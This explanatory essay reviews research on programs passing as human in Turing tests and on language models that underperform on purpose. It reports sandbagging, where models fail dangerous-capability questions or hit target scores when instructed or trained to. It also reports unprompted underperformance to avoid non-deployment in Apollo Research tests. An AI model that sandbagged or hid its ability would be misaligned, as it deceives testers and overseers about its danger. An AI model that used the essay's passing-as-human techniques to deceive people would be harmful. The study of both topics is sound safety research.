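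*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful delay for a program that impersonates one of its authors in a group chat. When a message arrives, the program waits ten seconds, or longer if the language model needs more time to reply, plus a small random amount. It then types at 40 words a minute, so an eight-word reply takes 12 seconds. The total wait was nearly always about 25 seconds. That is close to the human median of 26 seconds, but people's waits varied much more, and a few long ones raised their average to 35 seconds.

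A designer could copy this by drawing each delay from a skewed distribution. If human delays are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), with a median of 26 seconds and a mean of 35, then one reply in ten takes more than 70 seconds and one in ten takes less than 10. Anyone with a log of the timings could easily spot a program that always takes about 25 seconds. But the players didn't notice. Six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but none mentioned timing.

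### How the first Loebner winner fooled five judges

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) is a referee's account of the 1991 contest. Ten judges spent about seven minutes each with six programs and two people. Each conversation had to stay on a preselected topic, and the rules prohibited judges from using "trickery or guile". The judges ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

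On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs. But five of the ten judges took the best program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, for a person. The other five programs were taken for people only three times in 50 judgments. The rules may have caused one or two of these mistakes. The judges knew that there were at least two people, and there were exactly two, so a judge who took a person for a machine also had to take a machine for a person.

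*Learning to Play* (2026) counts the winner's typing errors among the means that misled the judges. The Economist's headline implied the objection that a test of intelligence had rewarded a program for typing badly. Shieber made the same complaint, writing that the contest rewards "cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". Parrying means giving a stock reply when the program has no better one.

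The transcripts Shieber printed suggest that the typing errors were not enough to hide the program. In one exchange, a judge complains that the program is being difficult, and a reply of about 50 words comes back 61 seconds later, which is an ordinary typing speed. The reply spells "therefore" without its second "e" and has a stray "O" after an "I", the key next to it. A hurried typist might make both slips, although the transcript can't show whether they were deliberate. But the reply also contains "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?", an error that a person typing in a hurry would not make. The judge had ended a sentence with "aren't you?", and the program had swapped "you" and "I" without adjusting the grammar.

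Shieber thought the clever part was Weintraub's choice of topic for the program, "whimsical conversation". According to Discover (1992), Weintraub got the idea for the program while playing with ELIZA, a 1960s program that posed as a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Programs of this type often produce nonsense, which one might also expect from a whimsical person. When Shieber asked how to unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules did not allow this.

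The organisers dropped these restrictions in 1995, and Hutchens reports that the programs then did considerably worse. PC Therapist still won, but only against other programs. Nobody seems to have tested it without its typing errors, so how much they helped is unknown.

One of the two people in the 1991 contest, Cynthia Clay, chose Shakespeare as a topic. Three judges took Clay for a machine, at least one because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Even in 1991, when the programs knew very little, some judges saw knowledge as a sign of a computer.

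### Characters with an excuse

Shieber called Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. But paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so PARRY could do the same whenever it could not interpret the input. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the experiment by proposing a model of an autistic child that never responds, and pointed out that a typewriter without a computer could run it.

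Later entrants gave their programs characters with more specific excuses. One Australian program claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, invented a cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, and so knew nothing from books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner also had a story about a boss who suspected the cleaner of stealing a radio, and Whalen hoped the judges would ask about it.

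A 1995 transcript shows where the excuse fails. The program insults the judge and, when asked about the insult, answers "I don't know" and then "Huh?" When the judge asks where the cleaner does the cleaning, the program asks what the judge means. It also doesn't understand a question about whose office it cleans, but when the judge asks "where do you work?", it says that it works at the university. Someone who barely reads might not know who is president of France, but would know where they clean and what they just said. Whalen concluded that judges had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with an irrelevant reply.

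Hutchens studied old transcripts and came to a similar conclusion. HeX, the more serious of his two entries, took a month to write and won the 1996 contest. It tried to recognise the trick questions that judges liked, such as sums and made-up words, and answered them with a joke. This meant it didn't have to do any arithmetic, unlike the machine Turing had imagined, which would do the sum and get it wrong. If HeX found no suitable reply, it used one of hundreds of templates to turn the judge's words into a non sequitur. Hutchens thought that word-for-word repetition was the biggest giveaway, so HeX was meant never to repeat itself that way.

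The best-known character of this kind is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that Vladimir Veselov and others began developing in 2001. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who wrote in English as a second language. Veselov explained that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, but nobody expects him to know everything. Judges could attribute gaps in his knowledge and sudden changes of subject to his age, and odd grammar to his writing in a foreign language.

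In June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, 33 per cent of the judges took Eugene for a person after five minutes of conversation, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They based this on Turing's prediction that by 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark for the test.

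Eugene's excuses also had limits. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered between two and four, perhaps three. A 13-year-old boy from Odessa would know that camels have four legs, and could write "four" in English. The character might make a judge more forgiving of any one strange answer, but it doesn't make the answers consistent with each other.

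### What a persona prompt changes

Weintraub and Whalen had to write their programs' replies or the rules for producing them. A designer using a large language model can instead describe a character in a persona prompt, and the model generates replies in that character.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as the judge and as the person the judge messaged.

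The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and other facts that the human participants would know. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The programs sent each reply after a short delay based on the lengths of the previous message and the reply, which roughly imitated the time a person needs to read and type.

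A program's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it instead of the person, so judges who were guessing would give it 50 per cent. The table shows the results of all 1,023 games.

| Program | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
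| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person about three times in four. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it is a far more capable program. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, so its score was not only the result of careless judging.

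Jones and Bergen repeated the test with games of 15 minutes, in case five minutes had been too short. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would, not because they displayed knowledge. Bergen added that they seemed better at appearing human than at working out what that takes.

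*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) suggests that at least one newer model can work this out. Segersven and Henttonen ran a similar test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They told the model about the experiment, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The prompt told the model to play a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes incomplete sentences, hesitates and is sometimes inconsistent. The character doesn't know everything and may forget details or answer evasively. The prompt also warned against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly approval and understanding everything too quickly. The 36 judges did no better than chance, but a test that small could have missed a moderate difference.

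### Whether the typos help

Jones and Bergen's persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. The prompt changed the model's age, personality, interests and vocabulary at once, so the gain can't be credited to typing errors or any other single feature. Reply delays can't explain it either, because the programs used the same delay rule with both prompts.

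To isolate the effect of typos, an experimenter could add them to the model's finished replies in a random half of the games. If the typos raised the win rate from 65 to 73 per cent, the experimenter would need about 520 games with typos and 520 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Jones and Bergen's five-minute test had 254 games with GPT-4.5 and the persona. Testing the delay separately would take a similar number of games to testing the typos.

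Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, offer indirect evidence from the transcripts that Jones and Bergen released. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words, and had GPT-5 rate the person and the program in each game from 1 to 5 on a list of statements. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the writer is human. Raising one rating by a point while the others stay the same multiplies the odds that the writer is human by e to the power of that rating's weight.

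| Trait | Weight | Odds of being human after one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | Multiplied by 3.9 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation, informal grammar | 0.71 | Multiplied by 2.0 |
| Lower-case texting style | 0.47 | Multiplied by 1.6 |
| Admitting ignorance and asking to learn | 0.12 | Multiplied by 1.1 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | Multiplied by 0.8 |
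| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | Multiplied by 0.5 |

The regression predicts who really was human, not whom the judges believed. The weight for typos therefore means that people made more small errors than otherwise similar programs, not that typos are the second-best way to pass as human. The judges were right only 54.6 per cent of the time in these games, so they evidently didn't make good use of such signs. The traits also overlap, which can distort individual weights and is probably why natural phrasing seems to count against being human.

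The negative weight for slang may mean that the models overused it. In the 1990s, Hutchens found that longer replies seemed more human, because programs then tended to give short ones. Language models tend to write too much, so short replies are now the better sign of a person.

Hasan and colleagues also used the 16 most important traits to train models to sound more human. In side-by-side comparisons, people more often judged a model trained this way to be humanlike. But the training changed several traits at once, especially reply length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of typos either.

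### Cues that misled the judges

In the Finnish test, each judge typed a question, saw two answers, chose the one that seemed human and gave a reason. Segersven and Henttonen scored these choices with an identification ratio:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The researchers counted a choice as undecided if the judge reported the lowest confidence. A ratio of 1 means every choice was correct, and 0 means there were equal numbers of right and wrong choices. The 36 final verdicts (17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided) gave a ratio of 0.03. The researchers then sorted all 178 choices by the kind of reason given.

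| What the judge relied on | Choices | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the participants started by looking at language style, but judges who relied on it were wrong more often than right. In 23 cases, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Two of these choices were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

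One judge asked a person and a model what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. The model suggested not worrying so much about what other people think, and the person suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the model for the human because its answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The person's answer was written more carefully, but its advice was more specific.

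Judges who looked for known traits of language models did better, but with only 24 choices the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39 per cent of the reasons, before agreeing on a final version. The result for language style is much stronger statistically, and it reverses a pattern from earlier games in which people pretended to belong to a group. In those games, language was the most reliable way to catch the pretenders. Language models are very good at picking up a group's way of speaking, which people find hard.

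Judges in Jones and Bergen's test most often cited language style to explain their verdicts, doing so in 27 per cent of games. They rarely asked the sort of questions Turing had imagined, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Weintraub had suggested something similar in 1991. But few judges tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

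Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain the models' success, because in each game a model has to seem more human than a real person. But if judges go mainly by style, a model with the right style can beat a person who happens to write carefully, as one did in the Finnish example. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

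### Imitating one particular person

Most of these programs only had to seem human, and the judge was a stranger who could not check their stories. In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, the program imitated a particular person, and the judges were that person's friends.

That person was the lead author, who supplied 434,085 messages from private chats between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and put them in a prompt along with the other material. The prompt included instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro to copy the author's vocabulary, typos, punctuation and emojis, and a reminder that it was "not knowledgeable about everything". Players discussed a made-up problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from a skyscraper,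 and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it. They did not know that an AI was taking part.

In ten games, the program and a friend of the author both pretended to be him, and another friend had to decide which player was the author. The judges chose the program seven times. In 20 further games, the program played against the author himself, and the judges identified him 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). The program may be more convincing as the author than his friends are, and less convincing than the author himself, but the study is too small to establish either.

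Interviews afterwards showed that the program's style was recognisable but exaggerated. One player noticed too many emojis, and another saw the same greeting three times in the same format. A third knew that the author often wrote "let's gooooo" towards the end of a conversation, but the program used it much too early. The program also repeated itself despite instructions in its prompt not to, the fault Hutchens had tried to eliminate in 1996.

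The program seldom invented facts about the author's life, but it rarely used real ones either. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The program received the same exchange and didn't react. It once brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the judge wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. It also didn't object when a player called it incompetent, although the author would have. That may be partly because the prompt instructed the model to stay on topic.

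### Why ignorance is harder to fake than typos

A program can imitate a person's typing errors with very little information about that person. A short routine can take any finished reply, drop a letter, swap two others and remove the capitals. The errors don't have to be consistent, because someone who types "teh" in one message may type "the" in the next. Patterns such as a perfectly steady error rate can reveal a careless routine, but a designer can correct them by copying the statistics of real typing.

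A program that feigns ignorance has to be consistent about what it doesn't know. Suppose a judge asks for the capitals of four countries, from the best known to the most obscure. People who know the obscure ones nearly always know the famous ones, so their answers nearly always fit one of five patterns: they know none, the first, the first two, the first three or all four. A program that claims ignorance at random, with even odds for each capital, fits one of these patterns only 5 times in 16, or 31 per cent of the time. With eight countries, this falls to 9 times in 256, or less than 4 per cent.

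Real people don't follow the order perfectly. Someone may know the capital of Burkina Faso because an aunt worked there. But that person can also talk about the aunt, so a program that makes up such a reason has to remember it and answer further questions about it.

A program could do better by fixing its character's education, job and interests before the conversation starts. For each question, it would still have to estimate whether such a person would know the answer and, if not, what they would wrongly believe. Programs that simulate students who get exercises wrong have the same problem. ChatGPT's prompt for the Finnish test describes a character who doesn't know everything, but doesn't specify what the character doesn't know, so the model has to decide that during the conversation.

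In Jones and Bergen's study, verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge picked a witness as human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". These verdicts suggest that the models copied a style more convincingly than they hid their knowledge, although they were not an experimental test of this. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model had mastered the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

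Admitting ignorance had almost no weight in Hasan and colleagues' regression, which seems to contradict this. But the statement GPT-5 rated combined admitting ignorance with asking to learn more, which a polite chatbot does easily. The rating did not account for whether a person of that age and background would have known the answer.

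## Language models that perform below their ability, on instruction and unasked

Trainee teachers need students to practise on, and exam writers want to know how hard a question is before they give it to a class. A program that answered like a weak student would help both, so researchers have asked large language models to play one. As in a Turing test, the hard part is pretending not to know things. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is playing a six-year-old but answers 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron.

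A model that can imitate a weak student on request might also pretend to be less capable in a safety test. Researchers have studied this both by telling models to fail and by giving them a reason to fail.

### Simulated children

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The parent's lines were fixed and led up to a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the chocolate move. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, and most children answer correctly by four and a half.

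Overall, the simulated children gave more correct answers and longer replies as their age increased. But on the chocolate question, GPT-4 was often right even when playing a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like baby talk but correctly answers a question that many three-year-olds get wrong.

In some conversations, the model first had to explain, as an expert on child development, how this kind of understanding changes with age, and then play the child. In one case the child answered "Cupboard!" and the model added a note saying that a two-year-old may not understand that Maxi doesn't know about the move. A child who didn't understand this would have good reason to say "drawer", so the model had described the weakness correctly but hadn't reproduced it in the child's answer.

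Another prompt did not mention the child's age but began with about 100 lines of a real child's conversation. Milička and colleagues call this the most effective way to simulate a particular age, but they also report that GPT-4 was too accurate with this prompt. They excluded replies such as "I don't know" when calculating the share of correct answers and analysed them separately. The stories are also so well known that the models had probably seen them in training.

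*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the title of the study of simulated children a "semantic shortcut", because the model simulates a less able child without becoming less able itself. The child's mistakes are still deliberate, since the prompt calls for them and the same model can answer correctly under a different prompt.

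### Whether the score comes down

To compare models with real students, researchers often use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Take an easy question with b = −1 and a hard one with b = 1, both with a = 1. A student of ability 2 has a 95 per cent chance of getting the easy question right and a 73 per cent chance on the hard one. For a student of ability 0, the chances are 73 and 27 per cent. A strong model that imitates the weaker student should therefore lose about twice as many marks on the hard question as on the easy one.

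In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar used this theory and 489 questions from a national assessment to place 11 models on the same scale as American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Without special instructions, the strong general models beat the average student in every grade. Some weaker models happened to match the students, but no combination of model and prompt did so across all subjects and grades.

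Benedetto and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions*, prompted models to answer as students of different levels. Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, wrote that such role-playing had shown only limited agreement with real students' answers, and they improved the agreement by putting examples in the prompt. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports that in one earlier system the unconstrained model scored 0.92 and the highest simulated level scored 0.90, and takes this as a sign that prompting pushes scores towards the top. This is weak evidence, because the best simulated student ought to score almost as well as the model. The complaint that harmless rewording changed the results is more serious.

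Newer models have not solved the problem. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used questions that tempt people into one particular wrong answer. Asked how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, many people say 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. The study gave eight such questions to 471 simulated people in each run and compared them with 473 adults. Each simulated person had a profile with a level from 0 to 4 for cognitive reflection, the tendency to reconsider an intuitive answer.

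Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 15,072 answers over four runs, all of them correct. The simulated people did describe their personalities on questionnaires much as their profiles specified. A simulated person assigned the lowest level of reflection could therefore still get full marks on the reflection test.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did make the tempting mistakes. On one of the two four-question tests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 33.3 per cent of the time, matching the human rate after adjustment for people who had seen the questions before. But about half of its simulated people got everything right, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Only 20 per cent scored two or three out of four, compared with 73 per cent of real people, who often fall for one question and see through another. Scores on the two tests also correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 in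 these three models but at only 0.36 in people, so the assigned level seems to have determined whether a simulated person failed such questions in general.

Turning off thinking, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers, removed most of the tempting errors that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro made. This is surprising because people tend to make these errors when they don't stop to think. The models may need thinking to work out what their character would get wrong, but the experiment doesn't show this directly.

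Prompting works better when it specifies which skills the simulated student lacks. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) found that models could then simulate partial mastery on multiple-choice questions. Claude followed the constraints best, GPT-4o came second, and DeepSeek followed them least, although it was good at the mathematics. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* describes another system, whose accuracy was 85.2 per cent on topics that the student's profile marked as mastered and 11.0 per cent on those marked as confused.

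### Expert reasoning with a wrong answer at the end

A language model imitating someone less able may match that person's score without making the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one. For 52 − 38, the child works out 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2, and writes 26 instead of 14. A language model told to play a child who is bad at subtraction might explain borrowing perfectly, reach 14, and write 15. A trainee teacher could learn to diagnose the child's mistake, but not the model's.

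*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the competence paradox. Unlike a person who hasn't learned to borrow, a model already has the method and can't "unknow" it, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers. Yuan and colleagues want a simulated student to apply the same misconception wherever it is relevant, so the child in the example should answer 71 − 46 with 35. The mistakes and explanations should follow from what the child is supposed to know and stay consistent through a long conversation. Where the misconception makes no difference, the child should do as well as its level suggests, for example by getting 58 − 32 right, since that needs no borrowing.

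Their paper argues for what to require and does not measure how often models fail, but other work suggests that the fault is common. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* cites a Python programming test that measured how often a simulated student's errors recurred. The rate was 7.8 per cent with ordinary prompting and 86.2 per cent with BEAGLE, a system whose design forces the student to stay consistent. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

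A chess network seems to keep its expert knowledge active while it plays as a novice. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that Maia-2's internal states represent threats and other features of a position almost equally well at every rating it imitates. They caution that this does not establish the same mechanism in language models. They also cite *LLMs Are Too Smart to Be Average* (Guo, Shi and Li, 2026) and earlier work by Benedetto and colleagues for the findings that the fidelity of the simulation varies between models and that simulated novices may retain expert reasoning.

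To fail on the right questions, a model also needs to know what students find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with more than 20 models and found that larger ones were not reliably better. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that the rank correlation between the models' difficulty ratings and the human ones averaged below 0.50, that GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, and that combining 14 models raised the figure to about 0.66. A model that misjudges difficulty this badly will tend to make its simulated students fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Que, Liu and colleagues, in *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, found that strong models also overestimate weak students.

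Some developers have therefore stopped relying on prompts. *PS2* (2026) blends a strong model with a weak one that has learned to make conceptual and procedural errors. It mixes their logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that the strong model puts the right answer 3 points ahead of a typical wrong one, while the weak model puts it 2 points behind. If the weak model's share of the mixture is λ, the right answer leads by

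3(1 − λ) − 2λ = 3 − 5λ

With only two possible answers, the blend is right 95 per cent of the time at λ = 0, 62 per cent at 0.5 and 12 per cent at 1. The designer can set any level in between, and the errors come from a model that really makes them. According to *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, this method kept simulated students in the right order of ability, while prompting for five to seven levels sometimes ranked a weaker student above a stronger one.

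### Failing only the dangerous questions

In a safety test, a model might fail the questions about weapons or hacking and do well on everything else. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do this when instructed to.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes the set-up. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, required the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Under control instructions, the same model readily gave the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises the result as selective underperformance on dangerous questions with general performance intact.

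The selective drop matters because a confusing prompt would probably have lowered both kinds of score. The models must therefore have sorted the questions by subject and treated them differently. The experiment shows that these 2024 models could do this when told to, but not whether they would have done it without the instruction. A model that follows such an instruction is obeying whoever wrote the prompt, and the person deceived is the tester who doesn't know about the instruction.

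Small models may be unable to underperform by working out which answers to avoid. When told to fail, Llama-3-8B largely favoured certain answer positions instead.

### Asking for an exact score

A model that suddenly failed everything would attract attention, so it could deceive a tester better by scoring exactly as well as a weaker model. Van der Weij and colleagues also reported that models could be prompted or trained to aim for particular scores. More recent results suggest that prompting gives much less control than training.

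In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option reasoning questions at a given percentage of their normal accuracy. They compared the results with those of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model they had trained to perform worse. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Requested share of normal accuracy | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, trained |
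|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% (when asked for 30%) | 23.7% |

With a target of 60 per cent of its normal accuracy, Claude Opus 5 should have scored about 58 per cent, but it scored 98. With a target of 40 per cent, it should have scored about 39 but scored 22.4, slightly less than guessing would give. This may be because a model that sees one question at a time can't count its mistakes. To score 58 per cent, it would have to get each question wrong with a probability of 42 per cent. If it instead makes the same choice almost every time, its score will jump from one extreme to the other as the target changes.

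The result shows that a frontier model's performance can stay the same when it is asked to fail moderately and drop too far when it is asked to fail more. This doesn't mean newer models have lost an ability the 2024 models had, because the questions and prompts were different.

Gan and colleagues controlled the small model through its weights. They trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, on answers from a weaker model in the same family. They could then multiply those changes by a number α before adding them:

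new weights = original weights + α × changes

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, at α = 1 it has the full effect of the training, and larger values exaggerate that effect. Gan and colleagues measured accuracy at several values of α on one set of questions, chose a value for each target accuracy, and checked it on other questions. The average error was 1.9 percentage points. The model could not reach the lowest target because, at high values of α, it gives the same letter almost every time and is still right about a quarter of the time.

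When its accuracy was set to match the weaker model's, the trained model failed more easy questions and passed more hard ones. The correlation between a question's difficulty and a correct answer was −0.60 for the weaker model and only −0.35 for the trained one.

### A reason to fail but no order

The models in these experiments were asked to score low, but a model also underperformed without being asked in *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the model learned that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50 per cent of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

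The written reasoning makes it unlikely that the model misunderstood the mathematics. It's less clear how spontaneous the behaviour was, because the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat to it, and a model might take the mention of a 50 per cent limit as a hint about what the user wants. When Apollo Research removed the goal from the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still underperformed, apparently to remain available to help people. That is closer to a model acting on its own aims, although the prompt still described what the model would lose by scoring high.

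These were 2024 models, but a later one behaved the same way. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 deliberately got chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score would keep it from being deployed.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a program to search for prompts that made models underperform. These prompts lowered scores far more than any written by hand, and those found using simple arithmetic also worked on complex reasoning tasks. The models had no special training in deception. But such a search finds the worst case, so its results are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on purpose in an ordinary test. The search could also find prompts that simply confuse a model, and those might lower scores on other tasks too.

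Giving a model a motive to underperform without also ordering it to is harder than it sounds. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test with data-analysis questions in which a note tells the model that it has answered 10 correctly and that any model with more than 10 will have its capability for sabotage removed. The system prompt gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, which the removal would prevent. But the prompt also says that the model should therefore covertly underperform, so a low score would partly reflect obedience.

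A good score on a test for sandbagging is also ambiguous, because the model might have passed by recognising the test. *In-Context Environments* cites work on training models not to scheme, which found that models reason about whether they are being tested and act covertly less often when they think they are.

Researchers also train models to underperform, so that they know for certain which ones are hiding their ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues used models that did badly unless the prompt contained a password. They call such models an imperfect stand-in, because the training instills the habit directly, without the model needing a reason for it. A model that worked out its own strategy might be easier to catch, because it could reveal the plan in its reasoning, or harder, because it could adapt to attempts to bring out its ability.

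The table separates these cases by what caused the failure:

| What called for the failure | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | A prompt to answer dangerous questions wrongly | The model is able to fail selectively |
| Training | A model that does badly unless it receives a password | Whether a detection method works on a known case |
| A stated consequence | A warning that a high score will prevent deployment | The model will fail for a reason it has been given |
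| The model's own aims | A low score with no instruction, special training or warning | The model is inclined to fail |

All the experiments described here belong in the first three rows, though the version of Apollo Research's test without a stated goal nearly fits the last.

### Other explanations of a low score

Outside an experiment, a tester sees only the low score, which usually has a duller explanation than sandbagging.

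| Explanation | What happens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer, and the grading program counts this as wrong | The full answers |
| Cut-off answer | The model reaches its length limit before giving a result | The length and ending of each answer |
| Low effort | The settings allow little or no thinking | The same questions with other settings |
| Misunderstanding | The model misreads the task or the required format | Clearer instructions and worked examples |
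| Playing a character | The prompt suggests somebody who wouldn't know the answer | The same questions without the character |
| Missing ability | The model never learned the skill, or its developer removed it | Whether further elicitation raises the score |

Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a model not to refuse may remove only the open refusals, leaving a model that answers badly instead, which looks much more like sandbagging. They mention a similar risk with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a dangerous ability. If unlearning works only superficially, the model scores badly but still has the ability. In both cases the tester would underestimate the danger, even though nobody intended the low score as a deception and the model need not have a plan.

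Length limits can distort results in the same way. Gan and colleagues had to account separately for cut-off answers in mathematics and code, where a model may need hundreds of words to reach a result. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Claude Sonnet 5 made more of the tempting mistakes with thinking turned on. Milička and colleagues conclude that any test of a model's ability also tests the examiner's skill in setting up a suitable character.

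After ruling out the other explanations, a tester still needs to know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* makes this point about its own test, since underperformance is relative to an ability that may be unknown. Researchers therefore ask similar questions with and without a reason to fail, and treat the better score as a minimum for the model's ability. This works only if the model doesn't underperform on both versions. A model that already expects a high score on weapons questions to have consequences may do badly even without a warning in the prompt, and the two scores will agree.

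## Judging from the answers alone whether errors are deliberate

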